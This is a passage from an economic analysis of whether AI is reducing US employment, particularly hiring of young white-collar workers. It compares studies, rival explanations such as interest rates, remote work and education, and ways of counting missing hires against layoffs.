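| Yale Budget Lab | National data | All workers | November 2022 | Mix of occupations, employment |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | Previous four years | Unemployment |
| Edlich and Slok | Occupation data | All workers | 2015 to 2022 | Wages, employment |

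The results vary most by age. The Yale, Apollo and Stanford researchers all found no large loss of employment among workers as a whole. In the Stanford data, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 18 points at ages 22 to 25, about 5 points at 26 to 30, and close to zero at 35 to 40.

The choice of exposure score matters less for the Stanford result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13% with each of them. But similar office jobs score high on most of these measures, so their agreement doesn't rule out some other problem those jobs share. Distinguishing AI uses that replace workers from those that help them makes more difference than the choice of overall score.

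Differences in data source and start date are harder to reconcile. Payroll records are precise but cover only one company's clients, while the official surveys represent the whole country but include few young people in each occupation. A study that starts in 2022 can include the end of the pandemic boom in its estimate, and one that looks for a new effect in 2026 can miss any earlier one.

### Rival explanations

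AI-exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which were affected by several other changes after 2021. The Stanford researchers tested some of these by adding controls, which in effect compare occupations with similar characteristics, such as sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25. The first results column uses firms with records since 2018, and the second uses those with records since 2021. Standard errors are in parentheses.

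| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

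The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, and the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of expensive capital on software companies.

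**Pandemic over-hiring.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterward. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the Stanford estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Data from before language models spread support the AI explanation less well. The 2025 version of the study found that exposure to AI didn't meaningfully predict young workers' employment in that period, but the revised version finds that it did.

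Employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the earlier gain by about November 2022. Over-hiring alone can't easily explain why the decline continued for more than three years after that. But exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT was released, and whatever caused that early decline may have contributed to the later one.

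**Remote work.** Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the decline in junior hiring than AI, because the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) also describes a New York Fed analysis in which companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. In that analysis, AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

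The Stanford gap remains after both controls for remote work. It also appears among jobs that people mostly can't do from home, so remote work can't fully explain it there. The exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers and receptionists.

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler got a different result using online professional profiles and job postings. They found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The Stanford researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP data, and the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work. The effects of AI and remote work are also hard to separate, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

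**Tax rules.** From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and software development in the year they spent it, which made programmers more expensive. The Stanford study tests this explanation only indirectly, by excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and the gap persists. This is fairly convincing evidence against the tax explanation, because the change is unlikely to have reduced hiring in jobs such as receptionist. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, and the gap has widened since.

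The control for education matters most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1 in the longer sample and from 19.3 to 5.9 in the shorter one. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education could also remove part of AI's real effect.

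The data can't separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education, because the two overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few exposed and unexposed occupations with similar education levels to compare. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from a decline of about 19 points to a gain of 3, so it includes both no effect and the full original gap. Among occupations with few graduates, the more exposed ones still did worse, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30, which is evidence that education isn't the whole explanation.

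Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't would be more direct, though adopters may differ in other ways, such as growing faster. ADP removes the names of its clients, so the Stanford researchers couldn't tell which firms used AI and compared states instead. In the states where people use Claude most, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. States that use AI heavily probably also have more technology companies and more remote work, so this pattern could have other causes.

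## Looking for missing hires as well as layoffs

The Stanford researchers attribute most of the shortfall in young workers' jobs to slower hiring. An estimate based on layoffs therefore omits part, and perhaps most, of AI's effect.

### How a company shrinks without layoffs

In October 2026, 2.1% of US employees quit their jobs. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has that quit rate every month and refills only half the posts. In the first month 21 people leave and it hires 10 or 11 replacements. After a year its workforce is

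1,000 × (1 − 0.021 × 0.5)¹² ≈ 881

A company can shrink by 12% without laying anyone off if it doesn't replace some of the workers who quit. It files no WARN notice, and Challenger counts no job cuts unless the company announces the plan. JOLTS records ordinary quits and somewhat fewer hires.

The result depends on how many people quit as well as how many posts the company refills:

| Share of quits refilled | Employees after a year, 2.1% quit rate | Employees after a year, 1.5% quit rate |
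|---|---|---|
| 90% | 975 | 982 |
| 50% | 881 | 914 |
| None | 775 | 834 |

When jobs are hard to find, fewer people quit. A company that expected to shrink by 12% through quits might then lay people off to reach the same size. Its layoffs would rise even though its plans for AI had not changed.

Employees quit roughly 32 million jobs from January to October 2026. If AI led employers to leave just one in 285 of those jobs unfilled, about 112,000 jobs would disappear, as many as in the middle estimate of AI layoffs for the same months. Employers would make about 11,000 fewer hires a month out of more than five million, a drop far too small to notice.

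There is some direct evidence that employers are holding back on hiring because of AI. *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (Axios, 2026) describes the January edition of the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, which collects anecdotes from businesses around the country. One IT services firm had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. In the Cleveland district, firms were making managers get approval before refilling empty posts, but officials there described general caution about hiring, not AI. The two kinds of freeze look the same in employment data, and anecdotes can't show how common either is. Overall, the Beige Book described AI's effect on employment as still limited. The New York Fed's survey is a better guide to how often AI reduces hiring. About 15% of service firms using AI said they had hired fewer people because of it.

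### Job loss and job finding

Slower hiring can also raise unemployment without any increase in layoffs. Let *s* be the chance that an employed person becomes unemployed in a given month, and *f* the chance that an unemployed person finds a job. If *u* is the unemployment rate, the flow into unemployment is *s*(1 − *u*) and the flow out is *fu*. The rate stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

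*u* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, unemployment settles at about 3.8%. If *f* falls to 22%, it settles at about 4.3%. Nobody's risk of losing a job has changed, but about 860,000 more people, or half a percent of the labor force, are out of work. About four-fifths of the rise happens within six months.

To get the same increase from job loss alone, *s* would have to rise from 1% to 1.14%. More than 200,000 extra people would then enter unemployment every month, which would be hard to miss in weekly claims for benefits. A three-percentage-point fall in job finding is much harder to notice.

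In practice both rates usually change, and economists need a way to divide the increase between them. The formula implies that *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) equals *s* ÷ *f*, so in logarithms the two contributions simply add up:

change in ln[*u* ÷ (1 − *u*)] = change in ln *s* − change in ln *f*

Suppose the job-loss rate *s* rises from 1% to 1.03% while the job-finding rate *f* falls from 25% to 22%. The first change contributes 0.030 and the second 0.128, so slower job finding accounts for 81% of the increase in unemployment and faster job loss for 19%.

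Analysts can estimate both rates from the household survey, because interviewers return to the same people in consecutive months. The rate *s* differs from the JOLTS layoff rate because some people who are laid off go straight to another job, and some who quit become unemployed. This simple version also leaves out people who move in and out of the labor force, which is a serious omission when studying people looking for a first job.

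### Who is taking longer to find work

Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used this kind of split to explain why unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. Kaymak found that workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not leaving their jobs any faster than before. The increase in unemployment was especially large among young workers.

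This strongly supports looking beyond layoffs, but it doesn't establish that AI is why people are searching for longer. Expensive borrowing or a backlog of applicants after the pandemic hiring boom could have the same effect in office jobs. Part of the problem for graduates also predates generative AI. Before 2000, young graduates left unemployment faster than people with only a high school education, and Kaymak's earlier work with Alexander Cline found that this advantage had been shrinking, according to Business Journal Daily. An unchanged rate of job loss also doesn't rule out layoffs caused by AI, because layoffs for other reasons may have fallen by a similar amount.

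In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, find that US unemployment has risen almost entirely because people are leaving unemployment more slowly. They used a statistical model to group people by work history. A "primary" group, about 55% of the population, is almost always employed. A "secondary" group, about 14%, is strongly attached to work but unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points in the primary group but only 2 in the secondary group. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 and 10 points.

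People with stable careers have therefore had unusual trouble finding work for a period without a recession. Borovičková and Macaluso also sorted occupations by how closely their tasks match the technical abilities described in AI patents. Since 2023, job finding has slowed most in the occupations with the closest match, such as programming, financial analysis and engineering.

A large fall in job finding within one group may explain little of the national change, because each group counts in proportion to its share of the unemployed. A 10-point drop among a fifth of the unemployed lowers the national rate by 2 points, as does a 4-point drop among half of them. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, applied this method to July 2023 through March 2026, using the rate at which people leave unemployment, whether they find a job or stop looking.

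Less-exposed workers in the primary and secondary groups accounted for about half of the national slowdown. Primary workers in exposed occupations had the largest fall, but they accounted for at most a third of the slowdown because they make up a small share of the unemployed. The same economists conclude that AI caused the unusual gap between the groups. The data can't establish that, because exposed occupations share other features, such as the option of remote work. The one-third figure is better read as an upper limit on AI's direct role among these workers than as an estimate of it.

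Goldman Sachs also found that workers aged 35 and over who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find another, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. However, the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate, which covers people out of work for six months or more, has been stable since August 2025. It also reports that college graduates still make up a smaller share of this group than of the labor force, though the difference is shrinking.

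### Young people who are never hired

A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer doesn't appear in the data as an unemployed programmer, because household surveys record an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they want. A graduate who used to wait tables appears as an unemployed waiter, and one who gives up and goes back to college may not appear as unemployed at all.

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, got around this by looking at people who enter the labor force and start work within the same month. They divided occupations into three groups using the GPT-4 ratings, and averaged the survey results over 12 months to reduce noise. Since November 2023, the rate at which young entrants went straight into the most exposed occupations had fallen by more than 3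 percentage points, while the rate for the least exposed occupations held steady. They found no increase in young people moving from exposed jobs into unemployment, so layoffs didn't explain the decline.

Atkinson and Yamco's results differ from Kaymak's in one respect. They found that unemployed people from exposed occupations fared much like other unemployed people, though their data end in September 2025 and the gap between the two groups may have widened since. The Richmond economists found only a modest fall in job finding among new entrants. However, they studied entrants who were already unemployed, while the Dallas measure covers people who skip unemployment altogether.

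The national effect was small. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the most exposed occupations' share of employment among 20- to 24-year-olds fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. This age group is about 9% of the labor force. Even if all those missing workers had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points.

Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found a similar slowdown with an exposure score based partly on what people use Claude for at work. They followed people aged 22 to 25 from month to month in the household survey and counted how many started a new job. They compared the quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations with the 30% whose occupations had no measurable exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards.

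Each month, about 2% of young workers started jobs in the unexposed occupations, and this rate stayed stable. From 2024, entry into the most exposed occupations was lower by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 had no such decline.

The 14% is only just statistically significant, so the exact number is unreliable. Survey respondents also often misreport job changes. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to school, none of which would raise unemployment. They found no clear increase in unemployment among exposed workers, but their method would have missed an increase smaller than about one percentage point, of the kind Kaymak may have picked up later. Anthropic also has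 an interest in the results, because it sells the technology in question. TechInformed reported that in March the company corrected the chart of these hiring rates because the labels for the two groups were reversed.

The Richmond, Dallas and Anthropic analyses all use the household survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate sources would be. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides separate evidence from administrative records that link employers to their employees. It compares combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. After statistical adjustments, employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. This was mainly because employers hired fewer young people, both to replace those who left and to fill new positions.

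By early 2025 the hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered, but the jobs had not come back. This can happen because the rate is measured against current employment. In an industry with 1,000 young workers, where 10% leave each quarter and 100 join, cutting hiring to 88 a quarter would gradually reduce employment toward 880. The hiring rate would then return to 10%, even with 120 fewer jobs. Analysts should therefore track the number of hires as well as the rate.

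The timing raises some doubt about AI's role. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers were using it, and in some of the paper's tests trends shifted as early as the start of the pandemic. Interest rates explain part of the decline but probably not most of it. Unexpected changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative job losses through mid-2025.

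### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest published figure for missing hires comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend.

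RAISE US is a nonprofit with more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). A large estimate makes its work look more urgent, but its partners might prefer a small one, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That measured decline accounts for part of the 1.5 million. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that never existed, and their number depends entirely on the path assumed for white-collar employment.

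Small changes in the assumed growth rate make a big difference because they compound. If the path starts from actual employment at the end of 2019, it runs for about seven years, with these results:

| Assumed annual growth after 2019 | Expected jobs in late 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as 2005–2019 | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 points lower | 32.9 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.4 points lower | 32.5 million | 0.6 million |
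| About 0.65 points lower | 31.9 million | none |

There is good reason to expect slower job growth, because lower immigration has sharply reduced the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady, and the population is aging. If unemployed people had filled all 1.5 million jobs, October's unemployment rate would have been about 3.2%, which is exceptionally low, instead of 4.1%. It is much more likely that many of the people who would have held these jobs are working elsewhere. The 1.5 million is therefore a reasonable measure of how far white-collar employment has fallen behind, but not of how many people are out of work.

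The report's researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Low layoffs make this plausible, but the gap can't confirm it, because it would look the same whether companies laid people off or stopped recruiting. The researchers also caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. If the whole gap had opened since April 2023, it would have grown by about 36,000 jobs a month, more than twice Goldman's April estimate of AI's net effect. Either Goldman's figure is much too low or, more probably, other causes account for a large part of the gap.

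Estimates of white-collar employment also depend on the definition used. Economist Gad Levanon classes finance, information, and professional and business services as "core white-collar" sectors. Employment in these sectors also peaked in April 2023 and had fallen 2% by June 2026, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). A count by sector includes security guards and cleaners employed by business services firms, and leaves out accountants who work for hospitals.

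The report's figures on job ads are closer to a direct measure of hiring, though companies may hire several people from one ad. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, it barely changed. These are relative changes, so if 20% of postings were normally entry-level, the share would fall to between 18.4% and 19.4%, which is a modest shift.

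### Job openings in October

Job openings rose in October in some of the same fields. Openings in finance and insurance and in professional and business services rose by a combined 270,000, while the national total rose by 214,000, so openings in all other industries together fell by 56,000. The national openings rate reached 4.6%, its highest since May 2024, after a low of 4.0% in December 2025, Irwin reported.

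This is evidence against the idea that AI has stopped employers from wanting office workers. It is not yet evidence that they are hiring them, because the national hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. Because JOLTS counts openings on a single day, the total depends on two things:

openings = new vacancies each month × average months to fill one

If banks post 100,000 vacancies a month and take one month to fill each, they have 100,000 openings at any one time. If they become choosier and take two months, they have 200,000, with no increase in hiring. Some openings are also to replace people who quit, so filling them adds no jobs. A one-month increase in a single industry can easily be sampling error.

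Hires in the same industries over the following months would be a better test. If hires, openings and employment all rise, white-collar hiring is recovering. But even if every one of the 270,000 extra openings in October led to an additional job, they would close less than a fifth of the estimated gap.

### Adding missing hires to a layoff estimate

It is tempting to add the fall in hires to the number of AI layoffs. That usually gives too high a total, because people also quit less when employers hire less, and a company doesn't need to replace someone who stays. The full calculation compares all the flows with what they would have been without AI:

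missing jobs = missing hires + extra layoffs − quits that didn't happen

Retirements and other departures belong with quits here. Suppose a company would have had 100 quits and 100 hires without AI, but with AI the year goes like this:

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Quits | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| Change in employment | 0 | −30 | −30 |

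Adding the 40 missing hires to the 10 layoffs gives 50, but the company has lost only 30 jobs.

The most useful addition to a layoff-based estimate is a count of posts that employers eliminated because of AI after someone left voluntarily. It is in the same unit as positions eliminated by layoffs, and the two don't overlap. No national series provides it, though New York's AI Labor Information Act would collect something close. Until such a count exists, other hiring measures can appear beside the layoff estimate, but most of them can't be added to it:

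| Measure | What it shows | Can it be added to layoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts eliminated after a quit or retirement | Jobs lost through attrition | Yes |
| Planned new posts that AI made unnecessary | Growth that didn't happen | Yes, on a separate line |
| Hires by industry | Whether employers are recruiting less | Only after subtracting the fall in quits |
| Job starts at ages 22 to 25 | Access to first jobs | No, it is a rate for one group |
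| Job-finding rate by AI exposure | How hard it is to find work again | No, it describes people, not positions |
| Job openings | Hiring that employers intend | No |
| Gap between employment and its past trend | The combined effect of every cause | No, it already includes layoffs |

For measures that count jobs, it helps to count positions and people separately. Suppose an insurer lays off a claims clerk because of AI and leaves the post empty. That is one lost position, even though it could appear in both a count of layoffs and a count of unfilled posts. If the clerk then applies to a bank that has dropped a similar vacancy because of AI, two positions are missing but only one person is unemployed. If a hospital hires the clerk, both positions are still missing but the clerk is no longer unemployed.
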